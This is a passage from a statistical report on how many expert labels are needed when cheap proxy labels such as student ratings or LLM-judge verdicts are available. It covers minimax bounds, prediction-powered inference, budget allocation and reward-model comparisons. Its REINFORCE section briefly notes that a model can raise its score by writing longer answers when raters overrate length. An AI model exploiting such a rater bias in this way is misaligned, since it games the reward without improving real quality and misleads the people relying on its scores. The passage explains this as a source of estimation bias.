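In the problems behind the first term, answers and student ratings always have the same joint distribution, so only the n expert ratings can tell one problem from another. Assouad's hypercube shows how r_in arises. The derivation here omits constants. Divide the space of pairs (x, z), which has d + 1 dimensions, into cubes of side h, and let a coin flip decide whether μ* has a bump of height h^(β_in) in each cube. The class doesn't limit how quickly student ratings change from one answer to the next. Each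 cube can therefore have its own small patch of answers, to which students mostly give ratings inside that cube. There are h^(−(d+1)) cubes, so each patch has volume h^(d+1). The expert ratings cannot reliably reveal a bump if n · h^(2β_in) · h^(d+1) is about 1, which gives

h = n^(−1/(2β_in+d+1)) and an error of h^(2β_in) = n^(−r_in)

The true score f* has a bump of the same height on each patch, but each patch is only h^((d+1)/d) wide. Smoothness β_out permits bumps this tall and narrow only if β_in ≥ β_out(1 + 1/d), which is equivalent to r_in ≥ r_out. Otherwise the bumps must be lower, and the rate becomes n^(−r_out).

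Su and colleagues also prove an upper bound for their method with neural networks in both steps. If m grows like n raised to a power greater than 1, the upper bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The company has to use a weight λ of at most order n/m when r_in ≥ r_out, and λ = 1 when r_in < r_out, in which case calibration cannot improve the rate.

### Which additional data help

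Su and colleagues compare their data arrangement with four others on the same class of problems. The bounds in the table are theorems with constants omitted.

| Answers rated by experts | Additional answers | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| n with both ratings | m with student ratings | n^(−r*) + (n + m)^(−r_out) |
| n with both ratings | m without ratings | n^(−r_out) |
| n with both ratings | None | n^(−r_out) |
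| n with expert ratings only | m without ratings | n^(−r_out) |
| n with expert ratings only | None | n^(−r_out) |

The straight-line conversion explains why the last four rows are equal. In the second row, only n answers have ratings, so the company must learn g* from n student ratings even if it knows the conversion exactly. The other three arrangements contain no data the second lacks, so they can't be easier. Student ratings of the n expert-rated answers therefore don't improve the rate unless students also rate many others.

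If r_in > r_out and m grows like n^a for some a > 1, the ratio of the two-step method's worst-case risk to the minimax risk in each of the other four arrangements goes to zero. The comparison leaves out separate samples, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from pairing.

Suppose d = 2, β_out = 1 and β_in = 3. Then r_out = 1/2 and r_in = 2/3, and setting each term of the lower bound to ε = 0.01 gives

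n = 0.01^(−3/2) = 1,000 expert ratings

n + m = 0.01^(−2) = 10,000 answers with student ratings

Direct training needs about 10,000 expert ratings, so student ratings replace nine-tenths of them. If a student rating costs a tenth as much as an expert rating, the total cost falls from that of 10,000 expert ratings to that of 2,000. These figures omit all constants. The upper bound also has logarithmic factors, which multiply its two terms by about 58 and 31 at these sample sizes, so it doesn't guarantee an error near 0.01.

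With two features, the company gains only if β_in exceeds 1.5 times β_out. The condition is weaker if the student rating enters the conversion simply, as in μ*(x, z) = h(x) + az. Then only h needs a flexible fit, and it has d inputs instead of d + 1. Su and colleagues show that calibration then improves the rate whenever h is smoother than f*. If h has smoothness 3 in the example, the number of expert ratings falls further, from 1,000 to about 460.

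The company probably doesn't know either smoothness level, so Su and colleagues also let it fit the score with several weights, including λ = 1, and keep the version that best predicts held-out expert ratings. If the held-out set is about as large as the training set, the chosen version still achieves the better of the two rates.

### The linear case

Linear functions allow a much more precise answer. Suppose f* is linear in d features and μ*(x, z) = b·x + az, where b is a list of weights. The expert noise then splits into two parts:

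Y − f*(X) = a(Z − g*(X)) + [Y − μ*(X, Z)]

The first part is variation in expert ratings that x cannot predict but the student rating can. Let q be its share of the noise variance σ². If neither part depends on x, q is the squared correlation between Y and Z once the average for x has been subtracted from each. Su and colleagues derive the leading term of the covariance of the fitted weights and find that λ = n/(n + m) makes it smallest. Under the same condition on the noise, their formula gives

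risk ≈ σ²d · [(1 − q)/n + q/(n + m)]

Additional student ratings shrink only the second term. With unlimited student ratings, the number of expert ratings needed falls from σ²d/ε to (1 − q)σ²d/ε. The table applies the formula to d = 100, σ² = 1 and ε = 0.05. It uses the formula's exact constants but ignores smaller terms, and the entries are rounded.

| Share q | m = 2,000 | m = 10,000 | m unlimited |
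|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,670 | 1,480 | 1,400 |
| 0.6 | 1,260 | 900 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 630 | 240 | 200 |

For Gaussian features and ratings, with q = 0.6 and unlimited student ratings, the method needs exactly 902 expert ratings, compared with 2,101 for direct training. Its first step is then least squares with 101 inputs and a noise variance of 0.4, so the risk is 0.4 × 100/(n − 102). No method could do much better. Even if the company knew a and g*, it could only subtract the first part of the noise from each expert rating, and would still face a linear regression with noise variance 0.4, which requires 901 expert ratings by Mourtada's theorem.

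The saving depends entirely on having both labels for the same items. Separate samples would reveal the weights of f* and g* but not a, and if the mismatch were also unlimited, the student ratings would give no information about f*.

A share of 0.6 is demanding, since it requires a correlation of 0.77 between the leftover variation in student ratings and in expert ratings. It is most plausible if the function uses only 100 features while the raters read the whole answer and agree about qualities the features don't capture. If the function used everything the raters read, their leftover variation would have much less in common, and q could be close to zero.

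Students and experts can agree on average even when q is small. If their average ratings match for every x but their individual ratings vary independently, then δ² = 0 and q = 0. Calibration saves nothing in that case, but a company that knew δ² was small could use the student ratings as they are. The two approaches rely on different facts about the raters, so a company with paired labels should consider both.

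### Estimating an average instead of a function

The best-known method for paired labels is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine predictions. Its targets are single quantities, such as an average, a median or a regression coefficient, and it supplies confidence intervals for them. If the company only wants to know the average expert rating over all its answers, the PPI estimate is

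[average of Z over the m answers] + [average of Y − Z over the n answers]

The second average removes the students' bias, and its variance determines the precision when m is large. Suppose Var(Y) = 2 and n = 200, so the average of the expert ratings alone has a standard error of 0.10. If Var(Y − Z) = 0.5, PPI halves this to 0.05, which would otherwise take 800 expert ratings. But if the two ratings are only weakly related and Var(Y − Z) = 3, the standard error rises to 0.12, which is worse than using the expert ratings alone.

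Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this problem by giving the student ratings a weight between 0 and 1, which the company estimates from its paired labels. With the best weight and unlimited student ratings, the variance of the estimate is (1 − q)Var(Y)/n, where q is now the squared correlation between Y and Z. This is the linear case with only an intercept. They say the resulting intervals always improve on those from true labels alone.

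That guarantee holds only as n grows, but the company needs the students most when n is small. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, because the weight must be estimated, the weighted method beats the plain average only if the correlation between the ratings exceeds 1/√(n − 2), assuming Gaussian ratings and unlimited m. The threshold is 0.07 with 200 expert ratings and 0.24 with 20. Using the same labels to choose the weight and to estimate the average can also make the confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels between the two tasks avoids this but raises the threshold to 0.35 at n = 20.

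Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, bring PPI closer to the method of Su and colleagues by first recalibrating the predictions on the true labels. They claim that their version always improves on using the true labels alone, even when the recalibration is imperfect. Mani and colleagues did not analyse this version, but it also estimates its correction from the same few labels, so it probably has the same problem at very small n.

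Extending PPI to a whole scoring function creates another difficulty. The natural extension starts with the squared loss on the student ratings and corrects it by adding, for each paired answer, (Y − f(X))² − (Z − f(X))². If the expert gives an answer 4 and the student gives it 3, this correction equals

(4 − f)² − (3 − f)² = 7 − 2f

which keeps falling as f rises. A flexible function can therefore lower its training loss by predicting an absurdly high score for that one answer. Su and colleagues point out that the correction can push predictions to the edge of the allowed range. Their own objective avoids this because it contains only squares with positive weights.

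### When auxiliary labels do harm

A student can supply more than one number, for example separate marks for accuracy and tone or the time spent on each answer. Each additional measurement may reveal more about the expert rating, but the company must estimate its role from the same n expert ratings. In the Gaussian linear case with k measurements per answer and unlimited m, the risk of the two-step method is

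(1 − q)σ²d/(n − d − k − 1)

while that of direct training is σ²d/(n − d − 1). Comparing the two shows that calibration helps only if

q > k/(n − d − 1)

We derived this threshold for this report, and its constants are exact. With d = 100 and k = 50, the measurements must explain more than 6% of the expert noise if n = 900 and more than 51% if n = 200. For d = k = 1, the condition on the correlation matches that of Mani and colleagues.

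Xia and Wainwright demonstrate the effect in a simulation with 100 true labels and 900 further items. The auxiliary data had one useful variable and 50 nuisance variables, and the method had no information about which was which. A parameter between 0 and 1 controlled how much of the label noise the useful variable explained. Below about 0.4, PAST was less accurate than training on the 100 true labels alone. In a similar simulation without the nuisance variables, it was never worse. They suggest using held-out labels to detect when PAST reduces accuracy, but leave a systematic procedure to future work.

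PAST outperformed training on the labelled items alone in their applications to real data:

- To detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, they had 510 images with true labels and 10,000 with labels that software had produced. The software's labels disagreed with the radiologists' on about 8% of images. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, rose from 0.55 to 0.66.
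- To predict the income of young Americans in 2004 from data collected in 1997, they used income in 2002 as the auxiliary variable. With 497 labelled people and 2,023 others, the share of variance explained rose from 4.6% to 6.5%.
- To predict smoking and other health problems in cities ten years ahead, they used a later census survey as the auxiliary data. With 91 labelled cities, the share of variance explained rose from 14.7% to 21.6% for alcoholism and from 58.6% to 62.5% for smoking.

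In the income and city examples, the auxiliary variable clearly contains information that the original features could not, because it dates from years later. The X-ray result is harder to interpret. With only 8% disagreement, training directly on all the software's labels might have worked just as well, and Xia and Wainwright did not include that comparison.

### Proxies that depend only on the item

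A proxy can also help even when it adds no information beyond x. If a language model always gives the same grade to the same text, and the scoring function takes the full text as input, then the grade is a fixed function of x and cannot explain any of the expert noise. It may still reduce the number of expert ratings needed, because it can capture a complicated pattern that the company would otherwise have to learn.

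Zhou (2026), in *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, analyses this case. The company can query the grader on any answer, so g* is known exactly and every expert-rated answer automatically has both labels. The difference f* − g* has smoothness β and a mean square of at most δ², but g* itself can be arbitrarily rough. Zhou proves a lower bound on the minimax risk of order

min(δ², n^(−2β/(2β+d)))

and an upper bound of the same order plus a term of order 1/n. If d = 2, f* is only Lipschitz and the difference has smoothness 3, correcting the grader takes about 460 expert ratings to reach ε = 0.01, while learning f* from scratch takes about 10,000, with constants omitted in both cases. If δ² is already below 0.01, the company needs no expert ratings at all.

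Zhou's method fits a correction to part of the expert ratings and uses the rest to decide whether to apply it. In a simulation with one feature, 20 true labels and a perfect grader, always applying the correction gave an error of 0.034. The held-out check rejected the correction in 65% of runs, which reduced the error to 0.003. The check protects the company only against doing worse than the grader. With 20 features, 100 true labels and a poor grader (δ = 1), the method had an error of 1.01, about the same as the grader's 0.99, while training from scratch had an error of 0.49. Training from scratch is not among the method's candidates, but the company could add it, as Su and colleagues recommend.

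### Simulations and homeless counts

Su and colleagues tested calibration in simulations with 100 features, 1,000 true labels and 10,000 additional items with proxy labels only. They used 700 of the true labels for fitting and 300 for tuning and validation. The outcome was

Y = s(X) + r(X)·U + noise

where U is a hidden variable between 0 and 1 that the score cannot use, much like a patient record that only the raters have read. Since U averages 1/2, the true score is s + r/2. Each of s and r was either easy or hard to learn, and the proxy took seven forms.

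The table shows the reduction in excess risk relative to direct training, averaged over 100 runs, for an easy s and a hard r. This was the combination in which calibration gained most from biased proxies. Negative numbers mean the method did worse than direct training.

| Proxy label | Calibration, λ = n/(n + m) | Proxies treated as true labels | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome without noise, s + rU | 73% | 77% | 60% |
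| One component, rU | 42% | −81% | −64% |
| The same with reversed sign, −rU | 42% | −125% | −91% |
| rU plus an irrelevant function of X | 20% | −110% | −79% |
| Hidden variable, U | 2% | −146% | −69% |
| Whether U exceeds 1/2 | 2% | −149% | −75% |
| Pure noise | 2% | −122% | −88% |

Reversing the proxy's sign did not affect calibration, because the first step learns a negative slope. A method that treated the proxies as true labels performed much worse after the reversal. The gain also depended on which component the company no longer had to learn. A proxy equal to rU removes the need to learn r, which helps when r is the hard component. The gain fell to 9% when s was hard and r was easy. The variable U is just as informative about the noise, but to use it the company must still learn both s and r from the true labels, so it gained almost nothing. This agrees with the theory, in which the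 gain depends on how simple μ* is as well as how informative the proxy is.

Calibration helped on average in all 28 combinations of outcome and proxy, but some of this improvement did not come from information in the proxy. When s was hard, even a proxy of pure noise reduced the excess risk by about 5%, perhaps because fitting a second model to many smoothed labels makes the final score more stable. The two versions of the hidden variable also reduced it by about 5% in those settings, so they showed no sign of helping more than noise did. In the same settings, treating rU as a true label worked slightly better than calibrating it, with gains of 12% and 19% rather than 9% and 15%.

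PPI did worse than direct training in 24 of the 28 combinations. In one of them, a single extreme run brought its average change to −12,641%. One would expect this kind of instability from a loss that keeps falling as a prediction rises.

Su and colleagues also predicted the number of homeless people in census tracts of Los Angeles County, using a survey from 2004–2005. Fieldworkers had counted people in 265 randomly selected tracts but not in another 1,545. The study used 148 of the counted tracts for training and 53 for testing. The proxy labels came from 24 versions of tabular foundation models, pretrained models that predict a missing column of a table from example rows. With λ = n/(n + m), calibration reduced the root mean squared error by 4.0% to 6.0% relative to direct training, depending on the version. With one of the models, the error was 23.2 people per tract for calibration, 24.4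 when the proxies were treated as true counts and 26.4 for PPI. When λ was instead chosen on 32 held-out tracts, calibration beat direct training for only 20 of the 24 versions, probably because 32 tracts are too few to choose reliably among nine weights.

The improvement was consistent but small, and it was measured on only 53 test tracts. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully cover this application, because the foundation models used the training counts to produce their predictions. The proxies included no new observations of the uncounted tracts, so they could not add information about those tracts beyond the tract features. The gain more likely came from patterns the models learned in pretraining, which makes these proxies closer to Zhou's fixed grader than to a student who has read the patient's record.

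## How many true labels does it take to check a proxy, and how should a budget be split?

Before the company relies on student ratings, it may want to check them against expert ratings. How many expert ratings it needs depends on the purpose of the check. Finding out whether students and experts disagree at all takes far fewer ratings than working out the right correction for every answer.

### Detecting, averaging and correcting

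Suppose again that the company knows g* and that f* − g* is linear in d uncorrelated features with mean square 1. Subtracting g*(X) from an expert rating then leaves w·X plus noise of variance σ², where w is the vector of the d unknown weights in f* − g*. The squares of these weights sum to δ².

Because the average gap between f* and g* is a single number, the mean of n such differences estimates it with a squared error of about σ²/n, however many features there are. But we can learn little about individual answers from an average gap. In the earlier table of four answers, an overrated answer and an underrated one partly cancelled, so students were only 0.25 too generous on average, although δ² was 1.25.

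To detect a mismatch of any kind, the company has to test whether all the weights in w are zero. A test can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real difference. Carpentier, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Minimax rate of testing in sparse linear regression*, find how large δ² must be for some test to keep both errors small. If any number of weights may be non-zero, the threshold is of order

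σ²√d/n

Well below this threshold, every test's two error probabilities add up to nearly 1, about the same as guessing. The theorem does not specify the constants. The guarantee that a test succeeds above the threshold assumes independent standard Gaussian features, Gaussian noise of known variance, and d no larger than a fixed fraction of n. The lower bound also assumes Gaussian noise, but the features need only be uncorrelated, with mean square 1 and tails no heavier than Gaussian.

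The square root arises because fluctuations in the noise partly cancel when they are added. The test of Carpentier and colleagues fits w by least squares, sums the squared weights and subtracts the average contribution of noise, about σ²d/n, to estimate δ². The subtraction doesn't remove the noise's fluctuations around that average. Each squared weight fluctuates by about √2·σ²/n, but the sum of all d fluctuates by only √(2d)·σ²/n. This cancellation doesn't reduce the error of the fitted correction itself, which is the whole σ²d/n.

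The table shows the three rates for d = 100 and σ² = 1, with constants omitted.

| Task | Squared error or threshold | Expert ratings needed for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average gap | σ²/n | 20 |
| Detect a mismatch | σ²√d/n | 200 |
| Correct every answer | σ²d/n | 2,000 |

Detection and correction differ by a factor of √d, which is 10 here, but the figure of 200 is too low for a real test. *Detection boundary in sparse regression* (Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen, 2010) uses a statistic that, for every pair of answers, multiplies the two rating differences by the similarity of the answers' features. Because the two answers have independent noise, the average product equals δ² without any subtraction. This test needs about 1,200 expert ratings to detect a δ² of 0.05 with a 5% chance of each kind of error, according to a calculation for this report that assumes Gaussian features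 and uses a normal approximation.

The 2,000 in the last row is also too low to be useful, because a correction with an error of 0.05 is no better than leaving a mismatch of 0.05 uncorrected. The company needed about 8,000 expert ratings to reduce the error to 0.01 when the difference was dense.

Carpentier and colleagues also show that σ²√d/n is the minimax rate for the squared error in estimating δ. The company can therefore learn roughly how large the mismatch is well before it learns which answers are affected. That estimate is enough to decide how to average an expert-trained score with a student-trained one. Sparsity helps detection less than it helps correction. If at most s weights differ and s is below √d, the detection threshold becomes σ²s·log(1 + d/s²)/n. When five weights out of 100 differ, this lowers the threshold from 10σ²/n to about 8σ²/n.

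A test can detect a mismatch even when there are more features than expert ratings. For dense differences, Ingster and colleagues derive a detection boundary equal to the smaller of σ²√d/n and σ²/√n. A test can reach the second value by comparing the average squared difference between expert ratings and student scores with the known noise variance. This comparison ignores the features, so it works for a difference of any shape, but it requires an accurate value of σ². If the company believes σ² is 1.00 and it is really 1.05, the test will indicate a mismatch of 0.05 that doesn't exist.

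Two independent expert ratings per answer solve this problem. The average of (Y₁ − g*(X))(Y₂ − g*(X)) has expected value δ², whatever the noise variance and the form of the difference. For the same error probabilities as before, this check needs about 4,500 answers with two ratings each. Both results are derived here, the second with a normal approximation. If the company assumes the difference is linear, it therefore needs less than a fifth as many expert ratings.

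### Checking a finished score

The company may instead want to check a scoring function it has already trained. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, prove upper and lower bounds for this kind of task. In their framework, a builder describes the intended behaviour through many requirements, each with its own loss function, distribution of examples and maximum acceptable loss. They call each requirement a "proxy", but they don't mean a cheap label. For the company, one requirement might be accuracy on questions about children's medicines, and another accuracy on drug interactions.

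The violation of a requirement is the square of the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the acceptable level, or zero if the loss is within that level. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua study the gap between the average violation over all requirements and the average over those used in training. The builder wants to estimate this gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − α. In this subsection, ε is an error in an average score, not an excess risk.

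For losses between 0 and 1, ε up to 1/24 and α up to 1/4, their proof shows that any method needs, in the worst case, at least

log(1/α)/(768ε²) fresh examples

log(1/α)/(192ε²) fresh requirements

Both bounds come from the difficulty of telling two biased coins apart. To bound the number of examples, suppose the model always meets half of the requirements. The other half have an acceptable loss of 0, but their loss is 1 with probability p. If training included only requirements that the model meets, the gap is p²/2. An estimate accurate to within ε must distinguish p = 1/2 from p = 1/2 + 6ε. Each example contributes at most 192ε² to the KL divergence between the two cases, and distinguishing them with error probability α requires a total divergence of at least log(1/α)/4. The estimate therefore needs at least log(1/α)/(768ε²) examples.

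Suppose the loss on each requirement is fixed at either 0 or 1, and the builder doesn't know what proportion of them the model violates. Another example from a requirement already examined gives no information about that proportion, so the builder has to draw new requirements. In the company's case, a thousand more expert ratings of answers about children's medicines would not show how well the score works on drug interactions.

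With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the bounds are 40 examples and 157 requirements. The constants are exact, but the bounds are very loose, since estimating a proportion near one half to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 draws under the usual normal approximation.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that matches both lower bounds up to constants. A simpler method, which tests every requirement on the same number of examples, needs a total of order log(1/α)/ε³. Noise biases the simpler method's estimate upward, because when the true loss is exactly at the acceptable level, a small sample will sometimes show a violation but can never show a negative one to cancel it. The better method tests many requirements on a few examples each, then estimates a correction from fewer, more thorough tests.

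If the company only wants a pass or fail, it can use a check that needs fewer labels and has exact constants. It draws 120 requirements, tests each on 35 fresh labelled examples (4,200 in total), and accepts the score only if the average loss is acceptable on all 120. A score that violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the check may reject a good score, because a requirement the score barely meets can fail by chance.

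None of these numbers depends on how many features the scoring function has, because the company fixes the function before the check. If the company uses the results to choose between versions or to retrain, it needs fresh examples for the next check.

### The factor-of-two limit for judges

People often collect paired labels to evaluate a language model with another model as the judge. To estimate what share of a chatbot's answers are correct, experts mark n answers right or wrong, and the judge marks these and many more. Using the judge's verdicts alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose several classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right whenever the judge is. A classifier then disagrees with the judge only when the judge is wrong, so more accurate classifiers disagree more often and get lower scores.

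Expert verdicts can remove this bias. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

Let ρ be the correlation between the expert's and the judge's verdicts on the same answer. The optimally weighted form of prediction-powered inference, described in the previous section, makes each expert verdict worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) verdicts without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance. Both verdicts are binary, so three numbers describe their joint distribution. The result follows from the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits the precision of any unbiased estimator according to how strongly the data depend on the unknown parameters.

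The second step shows that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is at least 1/2 but no higher than b, the share of the chatbot's answers that are correct. This follows from a short argument derived here.

1. Someone who predicts "right" for every answer makes mistakes at a rate of 1 − b. Following the judge leads to at least as many mistakes, and so does doing the opposite. Seeing the judge's verdict therefore cannot reduce the lowest possible error rate below 1 − b.
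2. If an answer is right with probability π, the variance of the expert's verdict is π(1 − π). This is at least half of the smaller of π and 1 − π, which is the error rate of the best guess.
3. The average variance that remains after seeing the judge's verdict is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. The original variance was b(1 − b), so at least half of it remains.

Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with experts on 90% of answers. In the best case, the judge flags every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 1,000 expert verdicts are worth 1,800 without the judge. In the worst case, a judge with the same level of agreement saves no expert verdicts at all. This happens if 95% of answers are right and the judge approves 95% at random, which gives about 90% agreement with experts and no bias on average.

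Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts or GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot responses. On MMLU, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the saving increased when they used the judge's probabilities, which contain more information than its yes-or-no verdicts. The factor then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to that of the model it evaluates.

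A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot could reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by a factor of up to four, if its scores are recalibrated. Larger savings are therefore possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The limit also assumes that the company samples answers uniformly at random and that the estimator ignores their content. Sampling separately within groups of similar answers might do somewhat better, although in experiments by Dorner and colleagues, adding a judge to this method rarely gained more than a factor of two.

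The theorem is about estimating one average, so it doesn't limit the saving when the company learns a whole scoring function. With a linear score, unlimited student ratings reduce the number of expert ratings needed to a fraction 1 − q, where q is the share of expert noise that student ratings explain. The theorem doesn't require q to be below one half. A proxy can also make the function simpler to learn, a benefit that doesn't exist when the target is an average.

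### Splitting a budget

Suppose an expert rating costs c_T, a student rating costs c_P, and the company has a total budget of C. Let N be the number of all answers with a student rating, including the n that experts also rate. The error has the form A/n + B/N, where A reflects expert noise that student ratings cannot explain and B the part they can. The company wants to minimise

A/n + B/N subject to c_T·n + c_P·N = C

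Moving a dollar from one kind of rating to the other should make no difference at the best split. One more dollar of expert ratings reduces the error by A/(c_T·n²), and one more dollar of student ratings reduces it by B/(c_P·N²). Setting these equal gives

n : N = √(A/c_T) : √(B/c_P)

and substituting the result into the budget gives the smallest possible error:

(√(A·c_T) + √(B·c_P))²/C

Both formulas are derived here and are exact if the error is A/n + B/N. In the linear example with d = 100, σ² = 1 and q = 0.6, A is 40 and B is 60. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 as the price of a human judgement, which can serve as the price of an expert rating here. If a student rating costs $0.05 and the budget is $5,000, the best split is about 890 expert and 10,900 student ratings. The table compares this split with other ways to spend the same money. Its entries use the formula's exact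 constants but ignore smaller terms.

| Expert ratings, n | Student ratings, N | Spent on students | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | $0 | 0.100 |
| 980 | 2,000 | $100 | 0.071 |
| 890 | 11,000 | $550 | 0.050 |
| 700 | 30,000 | $1,500 | 0.059 |
| 500 | 50,000 | $2,500 | 0.081 |

With expert ratings alone, the company would have to spend almost $10,000 to reach an error of 0.05. In the best split, about 89% of the money still goes to experts, who supply fewer than one in ten of the ratings.

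The company doesn't know q in advance, but a rough guess from a pilot sample is enough. If it assumes that q is 0.3 when it is really 0.6, it will buy about 940 expert and 6,100 student ratings, and the error rises only from 0.050 to 0.052. Whether to buy student ratings at all depends on their relative price κ = c_P/c_T. Comparing the smallest error with that of expert ratings alone shows that student ratings are worth buying if

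q > 4κ/(1 + κ)²

This condition is also derived here. Student ratings need to explain at least 4% of the expert noise if they cost a hundredth as much as expert ratings, and at least 33% if they cost a tenth as much.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for estimating the average quality of language-model systems. In its experiments, the cheap judge cost about a sixteenth as much as the model that supplied the reference labels. The optimal share of items with reference labels under the rule was about 17%, but the experiments used 5% and still ranked the systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using reference labels throughout. If the company only needs to know which system is best, it may be able to buy fewer expert ratings than the rule suggests. However, the best share of reference labels rises with the number of systems, because all of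 them can use the same calibration.

A company can also spend different amounts on different questions and judges. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) considers several judges with known prices and unknown noise levels that differ between questions. It adapts Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling that takes more samples from groups whose values vary more. This makes better use of repeated queries, but repeating a query reduces only the noise in a judge's scores, not their systematic difference from the true labels.

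The square-root rule holds only if both error terms shrink in inverse proportion to the number of labels. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) solves a more general version for systems that learn to act inside a simulated environment. These systems need data on how the environment behaves and data on rewards, and the two errors may fall as different powers of the sample sizes. At the best split, spending on each kind of data is proportional to its exponent times the error it still contributes. In a synthetic control task, their experiments gave an exponent of 0.96 for rewards and 0.11 for the environment's behaviour. On another benchmark, however, the formula with worst-case constants predicted a ratio of the two sample sizes that was typically about 2,000 times too high.

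The exponents change if the company's scores are smooth instead of linear. In the earlier example with two features, the lower bound for paired labels was of order n^(−2/3) + N^(−1/2). With the same prices and budget, and constants omitted, the best split is about 730 expert and 27,000 student ratings. The students' share of the budget rises from 11% to 27% because the part of the error that depends on their ratings falls more slowly.

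### Cheap ratings or accurate ones

The company can also choose how much to pay for each label, for example by asking students to spend longer on each answer. Timor and colleagues analyse this choice for REINFORCE, a training method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The model makes K practice runs, and a rater or a learned reward model scores them. If the errors in these scores are independent and average zero, the estimated direction of improvement remains correct on average, and the noise only adds variance of at most a constant times σ²/K.

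Suppose scoring one run costs c and leaves a noise variance of σ²(c). A budget of C pays for K = C/c runs, so the bound on the added variance is proportional to

c · σ²(c)

The company should therefore choose the price that minimises this product. The answer depends on how quickly money reduces noise:

- Averaging k independent ratings costs k times as much and divides the variance by k. The product stays the same, so the company gains nothing by paying for more ratings per run.
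- If doubling the price always cuts the variance by more than half, the most accurate scores are best. If it always cuts the variance by less than half, the cheapest are best.
- If some noise remains at any price, and the rest falls in proportion to 1/c, the cheapest scores are again best.
- If the variance falls in a straight line to zero at some finite price, the product is smallest at the two extremes and largest at half that price.

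This calculation covers only the variance from noisy scores. Practice runs also differ from one another, and more runs reduce that variance too, which is another reason to prefer cheap scores. But runs take computing time, and if each one has a fixed cost, at some point it is no longer worth buying cheaper scores to allow more runs.

The analysis depends on the noise averaging to zero. However many student ratings the company buys, it cannot guarantee an excess risk below the mismatch floor, δ². Comparing raters by variance times price leaves out this floor. A student rating with variance 2 at $0.05 has a product of 0.1, while an expert rating with variance 1 at $5 has a product of 5, so students look fifty times better by that measure.

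Timor and colleagues prove the corresponding result for REINFORCE. The mean squared error of the estimated direction is the variance of a single run's estimate divided by the number of practice runs, K, plus a bias term that doesn't depend on K. The bias term is the squared gradient of the total expected scoring error, so it measures how that error changes with the model's behaviour. If students rate every step half a point too high and all runs have the same length, the total error is the same whatever the model does, so the bias term is zero. If students overrate long answers, the model can raise its score by writing longer ones, and more practice runs will not remove this bias.

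## How does reward-model training differ from the square-loss setting?

Developers often train reward models on comparisons instead of ratings. An expert sees a prompt, such as a patient's question, and picks the better of two answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find this far easier than assigning calibrated scores. The earlier bounds don't carry over directly, because a comparison depends only on the difference between two scores. From here on, x is the prompt alone, and f(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x.

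### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual model of comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that every answer has a score r(x, a) and that

P(a preferred to a′) = Λ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where Λ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training looks for the function r with the smallest average logistic loss,

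−log Λ(r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻))

where a⁺ is the answer the expert chose and a⁻ the one the expert rejected.

Suppose 100 experts compare two answers to one prompt and 73 prefer the first. The loss is smallest when the scores differ by log(73/27) = 0.99. Scores of 4.00 and 3.01 achieve this, and so do 1.99 and 1.00. Adding any amount b(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x leaves the differences unchanged, so no number of these comparisons can identify b(x).

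If b(x) can have a mean square of up to B², the mirror-image argument for proxy labels applies to f + b and f − b, which produce identical comparisons. No method can then guarantee an excess risk below B² under square loss from comparisons alone. This bound is derived here, and its constant is exact. The unknown b(x) doesn't affect how the company ranks answers to the same question, but it does affect any fixed cutoff.

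Comparisons also measure score differences in units that depend on how noisy the experts' ratings are. Suppose each expert prefers the answer they would have rated higher, and the true scores differ by 1. If each rating has independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, the better answer wins 76% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry difference of 1.15. If the noise variance is 0.25, it wins 92% of the time and the Bradley–Terry difference is 2.46. The difference more than doubles because the experts are more consistent, although the true scores are the same.

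The hypercube argument also gives a lower bound for comparisons. If two candidates disagree by t about the difference between two answers, the KL divergence for one comparison is at most t²/8. A direct measurement of the difference with noise variance 4 would have exactly that divergence, so a comparison is at most as informative as such a measurement. If score differences are linear in d uncorrelated feature differences with mean square 1, substituting 4 for σ² in the earlier bound from Assouad's method gives

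mean squared error of the predicted differences ≥ d/(2n)

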